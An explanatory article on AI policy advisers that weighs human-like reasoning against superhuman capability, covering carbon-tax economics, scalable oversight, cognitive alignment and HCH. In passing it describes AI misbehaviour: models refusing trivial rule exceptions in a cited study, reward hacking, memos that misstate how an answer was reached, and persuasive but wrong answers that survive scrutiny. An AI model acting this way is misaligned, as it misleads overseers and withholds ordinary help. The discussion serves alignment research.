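# AI Policy Advice: Human-Like Reasoning and Superhuman Capability

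## What a policy adviser is asked to do, and why fidelity and capability pull apart

AI policy advice is the use of artificial intelligence to help people decide what a government should do. Most of these systems are now large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Their work ranges from summarising evidence to recommending a course of action, and governments already use some of this work.

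People want an AI policy adviser to have fidelity, meaning that they recognise its reasoning, can follow it and would stand behind it. They also want capability, meaning good answers to questions too deep for them to settle unaided. A system can easily offer both on small questions, but on large ones it can have one without the other, because the training methods that produce the strongest answers don't guarantee that anyone can follow those answers, and the methods that keep a system close to human reasoning tend to keep human limits as well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have several proposals for getting both. One is cognitive alignment, which means designing a system that reasons as its users do and reports that reasoning truthfully. Another is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which extends a person's judgment by letting them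 consult simulated copies of themselves.

### Whether to tax carbon, and at what rate

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system whether the country should tax carbon dioxide emissions, and how heavily. Many governments have faced some version of this question. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide, seven more than a year earlier. They cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a ton.

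In textbook economics, a carbon tax should equal the harm done by one more ton of emissions, so that emitters cut wherever cutting costs less than the harm. Economists call this figure the social cost of carbon, and estimating it takes a lot of work. In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projects population, income and emissions to the year 2300, feeds them into a climate model, estimates the damage from warming in dollars by three different methods, and discounts that damage back to the year of the emission. For a ton emitted in 2020, the result is $120, $190 or $340, depending on whether the discount rate starts at 2.5%, 2% or 1.5%.

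The discount rate has a large effect because the harm comes so far in the future. At a constant rate *r*, a loss of $1,000 a century from now counts today as $1,000 / (1 + *r*)^100. That is about $226 at 1.5%, $85 at 2.5%, and roughly one dollar at 7%. (This is a simplification, because the EPA lets its rates vary over time.) The choice of *r* is partly factual, and the EPA drew its starting rates from observed market interest rates. But climate data can't settle the moral question of whether the return that savers accept on a bond is the right guide to what people now owe to people in 2200.

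Between 2017 and 2020, by the EPA's account, its analyses estimated the social cost of carbon with the same models as before, but tried to count only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The estimates came out at $1 to $7 a ton, according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). In 2021 a new administration returned to the older figures, adjusted for inflation, with a central value of $51. Changing whose losses count, and how much later losses count, moved the estimate at least sevenfold even though the climate science behind it stayed the same.

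The parts of the problem also interact. The EPA's estimates leave out interactions between energy, water and land use, most effects of changing rainfall, and the chance that warming triggers abrupt change in a natural system. Omitted effects count as zero, so the agency thinks its figures are probably too low. A tax also interacts with household budgets, trading partners and the next election. Even a tax rate that exactly matches the damage does little good if it leads voters to elect a government that repeals it.

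The adviser's recommendation also can't be checked against a known right answer. The country can try the policy only once, the results arrive over decades, and nobody can observe the same country without the tax. Rittel and Webber (1973) went further in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, arguing that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false" because a plural society has no agreed definition of the public good or of equity. That seems too strong for some parts of the carbon question, since a forecast of fuel sales can be wrong, but it fits the recommendation as a whole.

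The lack of an answer key makes it harder for a supervisor to train and test a model, because both require a score. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, gave a language model the papers on Britain's compensation scheme for victims of infected blood and asked it to judge the scheme as a member of a high-level political committee. The model advised against adopting the regulations and wanted them sent back for timelines, impact assessments and budget details. Turobov called this outside the realm of sensible political decision-making. This was a single trial of a model that has since been superseded, so it is poor evidence of what systems can do today. But it still illustrates the difficulty of scoring policy advice, because the only standard available was Turobov's own judgment.

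### Four things that fidelity can mean

A system could be faithful to the ministry in any of four ways, and it can manage one of them without the others.

The simplest form of fidelity is *matching answers*, meaning that the system recommends the rate the ministry's own economists would recommend. A supervisor can measure this by holding back some of the economists' past recommendations and comparing them with the system's. But the result depends on whose answers are used and when they were given. A system that perfectly predicted official American analysis would have priced a ton of carbon at a few dollars in 2019 and at $190 by the end of 2023.

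*Matching steps* means that the system reaches its answer as the economists do, by estimating damage, discounting it, checking what the tax does to household bills and looking at competitors abroad. If the economists usually recommended a rate close to a neighbouring country's, a system could predict their recommendations very well by copying that rate without considering damage, and nobody would notice until the neighbour set a bad rate. A system can also follow the economists' steps but arrive at a different number because it avoids an arithmetic mistake they made.

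*Truthful reporting* concerns the system's account of how it reached its answer. If the neighbour-copying system writes a memo about floods and heat deaths, the memo may be sound economics, but it is false as an explanation because those considerations played no part in producing the figure. If a system instead chose its figure by searching through 40,000 simulated tax schedules and ranking them by a score that nobody has managed to put into words, a memo saying so would be truthful, even though no economist reasons that way.

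Under *endorsement on reflection*, advice is faithful if it matches what people would think with more time, more facts and better arguments. Perhaps the ministry discounts at 3% only because its manual says so, and after a month of reading the literature its economists would choose 2% and recommend a much higher tax. A system that recommends the higher tax today contradicts their current answer and departs from their current method, but it is faithful to the view they would come to hold. Nobody can observe that view in advance, so a system could also defend a bad recommendation by saying "You would agree if you thought about it longer". Two economists who both reflect for a month may also reach different conclusions.

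For an adviser, matching answers is the least useful of these, since a ministry learns little from hearing its own opinion. People mostly want advice they would endorse on reflection, but this is the hardest to measure. Recognisable steps and truthful reports are valuable in large part because they help people judge whether they would endorse the conclusion.

### Two ways to train a system

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Training changes these numbers to meet a goal, and that goal is what matters here.

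Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce human behaviour. The trainer shows the model a passage that a person wrote, hides the next word, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the person used slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model produces text much like the text it saw. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the method more generally as learning how to act by observing and copying one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. A model trained on ministry memos would write memos with the same habits and blind spots. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling, because even a perfect imitation falls as far short of the best choices as the expert does.

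Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a higher score. The model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable, however the model reached them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model already trained on text attempt each problem 16 times. It then calculated each attempt's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the right ones. Apart from a format requirement, the reward placed no conditions on the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from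 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's.

DeepSeek deliberately left out human worked examples, on the hypothesis that they would limit the model to human ways of thinking. An older and cleaner test of that idea comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of human experts, while the other, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing itself. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for longer then won 89 out of 100 games against a program that used much the same algorithm with human games and human hints added.

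Imitating people limits a model's capability less than this suggests. A model that has read the work of thousands of specialists can know more than any one of them, and it doesn't tire when reading long documents. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that just automating present human abilities and running them faster and at far larger scale could produce results beyond anything people manage. Several proposals for combining fidelity with capability depend on this possibility.

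Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to a carbon tax than to Go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, and the result of each game supplied the reward. A carbon tax needs another source of reward, because its real outcomes arrive too late to train on, and only once. A simulator can replace them, but the system then learns the simulator's omissions. If the simulator assigns no cost to abrupt climate change, the system will learn to ignore that risk. Human approval is quick and inexpensive to collect, but training on it rewards whatever convinces people. DeepSeek-AI faced this problem when it moved from mathematics to general questions and scored answers with a second model trained to predict preferences. Too many steps of that training risked reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure,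 so DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Policy advice will therefore probably come from systems that learned to reason in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, and that apply the same reasoning where they cannot.

### When the conflict is mild and when it is severe

How much fidelity and capability conflict depends on whether people can recognise good reasoning that they could never have produced. As with a puzzle, a solution can be much easier to recognise than to find. Suppose the system finds a way of returning the tax revenue that leaves nearly every poor household better off. The ministry's economists missed it, but they can check it in an afternoon with their own household survey. The conflict is mild in this case because training doesn't need to limit how widely the system searches, provided the system then explains what it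 found. Fidelity requires only the extra work of writing that explanation.

Now suppose that the best schedule starts low, jumps in the eighth year and then flattens, because of thousands of small interactions between power contracts, crop choices and foreign tariffs. Any summary short enough to read leaves out what makes the schedule right, so the ministry must either trust the system or give up the better policy. This is the severe case, and it is worse when bad reasoning looks good. Shah and colleagues give as an example of misalignment an AI system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system has the information needed to determine that they are wrong. The conflict therefore stays mild only if the people judging the arguments can tell sound ones from unsound ones.

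The evidence so far fits either case. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, which suggests that strong reasoning and human reasoning overlap a good deal. It later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. People could be sure those were good because the program won, but there is no such test in areas without a winner. DeepSeek's first model wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When the company made the reasoning more legible by rewarding the model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. But a bilingual reader could presumably have followed much of the mixed text, so we can't infer much from this about reasoning that no reader could follow.

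The carbon question probably contains both cases. People can check the arithmetic of a rebate, but it is much harder to check how energy, water and land interact. It also isn't obvious that a more capable system has any authority on how much weight to give future generations.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

This is already happening at the companies that build the systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The same paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher,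 as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." These self-reports show that expert staff already approve work they have not read closely, but not that the same systems give good advice on taxation. Code is also easier to check than policy advice, because programs can be run and tested.

The general problem is called scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human supervision in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The first definition concerns a shortage of people's time and the second a shortage of their ability, and a ministry could face either. It might receive 400 competent pages on the carbon tax by Monday, or two pages that none of its economists can evaluate.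 Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before that output passes expert understanding.

More reviewers would help with the 400 pages but not with the two. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they conclude that people will need AI help to supervise sufficiently powerful systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sorts the main ideas into four groups: having systems argue against each other, breaking a hard evaluation into pieces that people can judge, supervising the steps of the reasoning as well as its result, and replacing some human judgment with written principles. There is still little firm evidence for these methods outside a few fields. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the results for supervising steps come mainly from mathematics and programming, and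 says it is too early to rank the methods for systems working in the real world. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading developer using such a protocol in production.

Methods for supervising stronger AI advisers would carry a risk even if they worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use the same techniques to push capabilities past the point where people can reliably monitor them. Such methods would also give ministries a reason to consult stronger advisers.

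## Teaching an AI to reason as the people it advises do

People would find it easier to supervise an adviser whose way of reasoning they already know. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to develop methods for cognitive alignment, in which a system reasons as its users would if they had enough time and information. A finance ministry, for example, would get an adviser that weighs emissions against household bills as its own economists do, but can read every study on the subject first. Keswani and colleagues say this may be the only kind of AI that some people, organisations and governments will trust to act for them when the stakes are high, though they don't claim it is always the best kind.

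### From people's choices to a model of their reasoning

A developer has to find out how people reason before building an AI that reasons the same way. Much of the work so far is about deciding which of two patients should get an available kidney, a smaller problem than carbon taxation but one that also has no known correct answers to check against.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked each person which facts about a patient should matter, then showed them three pairs of patients and asked which patient they would choose and why. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules in which a fact's importance did not grow in proportion to its size. One of them cared whether a patient had children but not how many, because the suffering seemed enormous whether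 one child or two lost a parent. Some participants let a single fact decide the hard cases, while others gave each patient points and added them up. Given five descriptions of how people decide, many participants said that weighting the facts fitted them best, but they couldn't give precise weights.

A ministry could do the same with pairs of tax designs. It could also check whether its economists decide the way they said they do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues suggest recording which figures people look up first, and changing one figure at a time to see whether their choices change as their stated reasons imply.

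The developer then has to choose a class of models, which is the general form of the rule the computer will look for. A common choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An economist, however, might give a tax design one point for each percentage point it cuts from emissions, then subtract 20 points if it costs a typical poor household more than $100 a year and nothing otherwise. The table compares her scores with those of two weighted sums that subtract a fixed amount for every dollar of that cost.

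| Design | Emissions cut | Yearly cost to a poor household | Economist's threshold rule | Weighted sum, 0.1 points per dollar | Weighted sum, 0.3 points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $120 | 10 | 18 | −6 |
| B | 20% | $80 | 20 | 12 | −4 |
| C | 30% | $90 | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| D | 20% | $10 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

The economist prefers B to A and C to D. The lighter weight gets the first choice wrong, the heavier weight gets the second wrong, and no weight in between gets both right. A weighted sum ranks B above A only if a $40 saving outweighs ten points of emissions cuts, which requires a weight above 0.25 points per dollar. It ranks C above D only if an $80 saving doesn't outweigh the same ten points, which requires a weight below 0.125. But if both designs in every test pair cost less than $100, a weighted sum with a small enough weight would predict her choices almost perfectly,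 and nobody would notice that it doesn't match how she reasons.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a class wide enough to hold both kinds of rule. Their model first turns each fact about an option into a score, using a separate curve *h* for each fact, and then adds the scores:

*s*(A) = *h*₁(A₁) + *h*₂(A₂) + …

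P(choose A over B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B))

Here A₁ is the first fact about option A, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With the most common version of σ, equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. The model is a weighted sum if every curve is a straight line, and it is the economist's rule if the curve for household cost is flat and then drops at $100. One fact can also change the curve for another. In the model fitted to one real participant, the years of life a transplant would add affected the score only when the patient had no dependents.

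Fitting the model means finding the curves that make a person's recorded choices most probable. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. In each of two sets of kidney decisions, one by 15 people and the other by 40, their model correctly predicted 90% of the test choices. Logistic regression, the standard weighted-sum method, predicted 90% and 89%. The difference was larger for five simulated people whom the researchers had programmed with rules such as thresholds. The fitted curves predicted 89% of those choices, and logistic regression predicted 85%.

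So the new class predicts real people hardly any better, and its main advantage is that people can read it. For one simulated person, the fitted curves showed a step at "any dependents" and another at six years on the waiting list, which matched the rules the researchers had written. With a real person there is nothing to compare the curves to, and a curve with a step could predict her choices well even if she made them some other way.

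The last stage is to show the model to its user and let the user correct it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each curve as a graph that the user can reshape. If the graph shows a sudden drop at $100, the economist might defend it because newspapers will report a three-figure bill, or she might decide it makes no sense and smooth it out. Smoothing it will make the model predict her past choices less well, but she may want that. It isn't yet clear that people can use such graphs, and Cousins and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Corrections may not last either, since four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed an opinion while explaining it.

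### Whether people want an AI that reasons like them

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans online and excluded eight who had finished unusually fast or slowly. The survey described three types of AI. "Process-Hidden AI" cannot accurately explain how it reached its output. "Machine-Reasoning AI" can, but its reasoning may feel foreign to people. "Human-Reasoning AI" can too, and its designers meant it to reason like a thoughtful, informed person.

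The survey asked participants to suppose that all three types of AI were equally accurate. 86.6% could then imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. Participants needed to think of only one such situation to say yes, so their answers about 16 particular tasks are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of the tasks, which included advising on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding bail and choosing military targets. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for software faults, investment risk and credit card fraud, and towards the type that explained nothing for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

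None of the 16 tasks was policy advice, although one participant who was asked for examples wrote "Advice on politics, morals, or philosophy". Setting a carbon tax resembles both groups of tasks. Estimating damage from warming is a bit like assessing investment risk, while choosing a discount rate involves deciding what people now owe to people in 2200, which is a moral dilemma. If the pattern carried over, people would accept unfamiliar reasoning about the damage but want familiar reasoning about the discount rate. This is a guess that a survey could easily test.

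Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI, first for low-stakes and then for high-stakes decisions. When the stakes rose, the average rating went up by 0.80 for a clear explanation, by 0.76 for correcting the user's errors, and by 0.37 for deciding as the user would, the smallest increase of the five. People facing a serious decision apparently care more about understanding the adviser and having it catch their mistakes than about having it resemble them.

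This survey shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because it asked a small American sample about imaginary systems. The descriptions also weren't neutral, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. And since participants had to assume equal accuracy, a ministry can't use their answers to estimate how much accuracy people would give up to get reasoning they recognise.

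### Two obstacles

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues think current methods fail to deliver cognitive alignment for two reasons. The first is that nobody can verify a model's explanations of its decisions. Most systems trained on human preferences are neural networks, whose calculations people cannot read directly, and the reasoning that a language model writes out often differs from the computation behind its answer. Training a model to follow written principles doesn't solve this, because the model citing a principle in its advice doesn't prove that the principle affected its decision.

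The other obstacle is that the reasoning may be unfamiliar even when people can see all of it. The economist can inspect every part of a weighted sum, but it will still look wrong to her if she thinks in thresholds. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers have tested whether people understand the explanations from under 1% of methods for explaining AI decisions, and that even experts often misunderstand them in these tests.

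Methods that remove one obstacle tend to run into the other. The models that Cousins and colleagues fit are small enough to read in full, but they handle only choices between two options, each described by four or five numbers, and can't read a report on rebates. A language model can read the report and write a memo in the ministry's style, but nobody can confirm that the memo describes how it reached its recommendation. A ministry might combine the two by having a language model estimate each design's emissions cut and household cost, and a small fitted model choose between the designs. The choice would then be easy to inspect, but most of the difficult reasoning goes into the estimates, which would still come from a language model whose reasoning nobody can check.

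An adviser may not need to match its users in every respect. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues describe research on military medics, who must decide how much danger to accept to reach a casualty. The medics would hand such decisions to a colleague who tolerated somewhat more or less risk than they did. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often would not hand them to a colleague who put their own group first. Similarly, a ministry might tolerate an adviser that discounts at 2% when its economists would choose 2.5%, but reject one that gives no weight to losses abroad.

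### Training language models on human explanations

Since policy advice will mostly come from language models, it matters whether training can bring their judgment closer to people's. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested this with ten situations in which following a rule has an awkward result. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour and pay no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% bought the flour. The language models in the study almost always refused to make exceptions, even tiny ones. Even when told to judge by consequences, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to buy the flour, partly on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it narrowed the average gap between the model's refusal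 rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, training them further on a small set of examples. Some versions learned only from people's yes-or-no answers, and others also learned from people's explanations. GPT-4o's gap was 42.6 points before fine-tuning, 29.3 after training on answers alone and 15.9 after training with explanations, even though it was given only 50 explanations per situation, compared with 303 answers. The two tests did not cover exactly the same situations, so this comparison is slightly uneven. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers alone narrowed the gap more, from 37.4 points to 16.2, compared with 21.9 when explanations were included.

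DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The results support this for GPT-4o but not for Gemini. The researchers suggest that more answers can make up for missing explanations, but both models received the same 303 answers, so quantity doesn't explain why answers alone worked so much better for Gemini than for GPT-4o.

The training also carried over to new situations. After learning from explanations in one situation, GPT-4o came within 23.6 points of people's refusal rates in others, and Gemini came within 15.8. The researchers checked whether the models had just learned to refuse less often in general and concluded that they had not. But all of these figures measure only how closely the models' answers match people's. A model trained on explanations may write better explanations and make more human choices without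 basing those choices on the explanations. Both models are also well behind today's best, which may handle exceptions differently without any extra training.

It isn't clear that a government should want this flexibility. In another situation, a family earns one dollar more than the limit for a welfare benefit, and 79.1% of people approved the benefit anyway. An official who did that would soon have to explain why a family two dollars over the limit should be refused. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict rule-following may be better where exceptions have legal consequences or affect many other people. They also note that specialists may stick closer to policy than the laypeople in their sample, so a ministry would need explanations from its own staff.

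### Models that predict human decisions

Other researchers have tried to build one model that predicts human choices in general. Binz and colleagues made the best-known, Centaur, by fine-tuning a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, their data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks, and Centaur predicted those choices better than specialised models built for each task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur also outperformed existing models on some tasks outside its training data.

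Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of how people think. Pirolli instead calls it a step towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise criticises the idea that matching people's behaviour is a sign of matching the underlying mechanisms. The same objection applies to the tax adviser that copies a neighbouring country's rate.

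An opaque predictor can still help researchers build a readable one. Binz and colleagues later used Centaur as a benchmark, refining a simple model of a task until it predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did. If a ministry's readable model predicted 80% of its economists' choices and an opaque one predicted 90%, the ministry would know that the readable model was missing something about how they reason.

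There is little evidence that such models work far from their training data. Even a new laboratory task is very different from making a recommendation on carbon pricing. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues say that models of human decisions have tended to depend heavily on context, and that those that capture human reasoning in one field often fail in another. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful example. It applies two methods that others developed for medical triage, one using language models and one that looks up similar past cases, to choosing health insurance. The methods did about equally well at matching three customers with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. But the researchers invented all three customers and defined each by a single number, and a real economist would be much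 harder to match.

### Copying how people reason, or how they try to

A model that copies people well will also copy their mistakes. Suppose an official picks tax design A over design B 70% of the time when A comes first on the page, but only 50% of the time when it comes second. A model trained purely to predict her choices should learn this quirk, because doing so improves its predictions. Cousins and colleagues propose a model that cannot learn it, because they require the probability of choosing A over B to be the same in either order. If she saw each order equally often, their model would predict about 60% for both.

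This makes the model a less accurate copy of the official but probably a better adviser, since she would be unlikely to defend a preference for whatever comes first. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe how a person would ideally decide, and they ask whether ruling out departures from that ideal aligns an AI with how people actually think or with an improved version of it.

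Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues mostly want the improved version. Their examples include a doctor who wants an AI to decide as she would when calm and rested, and a hiring manager who says he values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They suggest the system show the manager this conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision. Unlike a pure copy, an adviser built this way could tell the ministry things it doesn't already think.

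It is hard to know which habits are mistakes. Being swayed by the order of options on a page is clearly a mistake, but the $100 threshold could be a mental shortcut or a considered view about what voters will accept, and the economist would make the same choices either way. Her explanation might settle it, but people don't always know why they decide as they do. In the kidney interviews, some participants said they were trying to weight the facts, though many people's actual reasons involved thresholds. A developer who takes such statements at face value would replace the thresholds with a weighted sum, and might remove a moral judgment along with the shortcut.

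### Whether human-like reasoning costs accuracy

Some critics think this effort is misplaced because people should trust an AI based on its performance, regardless of how it reasons. Others accept that human-like reasoning would be useful but expect it to reduce accuracy too much. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues reply that there is no principled reason why it must, and they cite the kidney models as early evidence that it doesn't always.

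The models in the kidney experiments lost no accuracy, but accuracy there meant predicting the person's own choice, which a model built to resemble that person should do well. At least where advice is concerned, the critics worry about whether the choices are good. No kidney experiment measured that, because nobody had an independent standard for who should get the kidney. Go has such a standard, and there the network that better predicted professionals' moves was the weaker player.

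In principle, limiting an AI to human-like rules can also make its advice worse. Those rules are a subset of all possible rules, so the best of them can equal the best rule overall but never beat it. The limit can still help when data are scarce, because it keeps the computer from fitting accidental patterns. This may be why the model from Cousins and colleagues slightly outperformed a neural network on the simulated people, at 89% against 87%. That advantage shrinks with plenty of data or a good simulator to practise on, and the limit is harmless only if the best rule is one that people could reason with.

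Reasoning as the ministry's economists do is probably enough for much of the carbon tax. If they would design a good rebate given another six months, a system that reasons as they do could design it in an afternoon, and they could check every step. It would still miss the schedule that jumps in the eighth year, since no economist would think to trace the interactions behind it. It would also share the ministry's blind spots. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that reasons differently can sometimes catch errors that people overlook. But the restriction limits only the kind of step the system takes, so the system could still go well beyond any one economist by taking many more of these familiar steps than a person has time for.

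## Extending human judgment by letting it consult copies of itself

One way for a person to take more steps than she has time for is to consult copies of herself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, developed this idea and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the proposal's best-known critics, suggested using an acronym that contains itself. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

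When Christiano first published the post in 2016, he thought HCH was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH is therefore an attempt to define what a person would endorse on reflection, replacing a view nobody can observe with the result of a definite procedure that researchers can approximate and argue about.

### The recursion and the size of the tree

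Write H(Q, M) for the answer a person gives to question Q when she can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine that satisfies this equation for every question:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so the equation describes the machine without telling anyone how to build it. Stopping the recursion at a fixed depth turns it into something that people could, in principle, carry out:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q, no machine)

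HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

Suppose the person is an economist at the finance ministry who has one day for each question. When the minister asks what carbon tax to set, she asks her copies how much harm another ton of emissions does, what the tax would cost poor households, how competitors abroad would respond, and so on. The copy who gets the question about harm asks further copies about crop losses and heat deaths. A copy whose question is small enough answers it herself, and each answer goes back to whoever asked the question.

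If everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, and the tree goes four levels down from the minister's question, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 tasks. At a day each, that is about 44 years of work for someone who works 250 days a year. No copy works for more than a day, and each sees only her own question and the answers to her subquestions, so the copy who estimates heat deaths may not know that anyone is considering a tax.

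A reader of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, every copy will do the same and nobody will do any work. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh needs a better strategy, such as answering the questions he can, splitting the others into smaller ones, passing down a note of how far he has divided the problem, and reporting back when he is stuck. The quality of HCH therefore depends on both what the person knows and how well they delegate.

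### Versions that a computer could run

Nobody can copy an economist, so Christiano defined versions that use existing kinds of algorithm instead of a perfect copy. In the version that uses a predictor, an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P. When asked about the carbon tax, P predicts what the economist would answer if P had already helped her with the subquestions. Christiano expected this step-by-step version to predict less well than asking P to predict the output of the whole ideal tree at once, but to be easier to build.

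In the reward-maximiser's version, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting the system. He also described a market version, in which traders bet on what a person will say after consulting the market.

None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it. Christiano hoped they could be equally capable while still reflecting the person's enlightened judgment, but he wasn't sure. He guessed that the reward-maximiser's version could probably match the algorithm inside it and that the other two probably couldn't. This fits the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. A reward-maximiser can offer the economist a tax design she would never have proposed, if she would rate it highly on seeing it, but it can also offer her a bad design with a very persuasive argument.

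How much this matters depends on how easily she is persuaded. Christiano remarked that the more guarded the human is, the less capable the system becomes, but the more likely it is to reflect her interests. An economist who accepts only what she can check will reject some excellent advice because she can't follow it. If she is more open to strange arguments, she will get more out of her copies but be easier to mislead. A person using HCH therefore still faces the conflict between fidelity and capability when she decides how to treat her assistants' answers. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have both.

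### Amplify, distil, repeat

Even with a good predictor, answering a question through a tree of 11,111 tasks is slow. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train one fast model to give the answers such a tree would give. The method is for tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor judge how well a system does them. Economic policy is one of the paper's examples.

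The method relies on amplification, which means using many calls to a weak system to build a stronger one. In an example of Christiano's, a model can't work out on its own whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with 20 seconds to spare asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The model's answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

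Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time:

1. A person receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to the model, and uses the replies to write an answer. The researchers record each decision.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict which subquestions the person asks and how she combines the replies.
3. The second model takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the first model's help. This produces a large set of questions and answers.
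4. The first model trains on that set until it can give similar answers directly, without asking any subquestions. This step is distillation.

The improved model then answers the subquestions in the next round. At first its replies are random, so the person can answer only what she already knows, and the model learns those answers. She can then use the model's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model also learns to answer. The model is always trained to match the person and the model working together, who perform slightly better than the model alone.

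*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains how this leads to HCH. Amp(M) is a person answering questions with access to a model M, and training pushes M to imitate Amp(M). Training stops changing M only when the two give the same answers. At that point M = Amp(M), which is the HCH equation again. Reaching it exactly would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time, so any real system would only approximate HCH.

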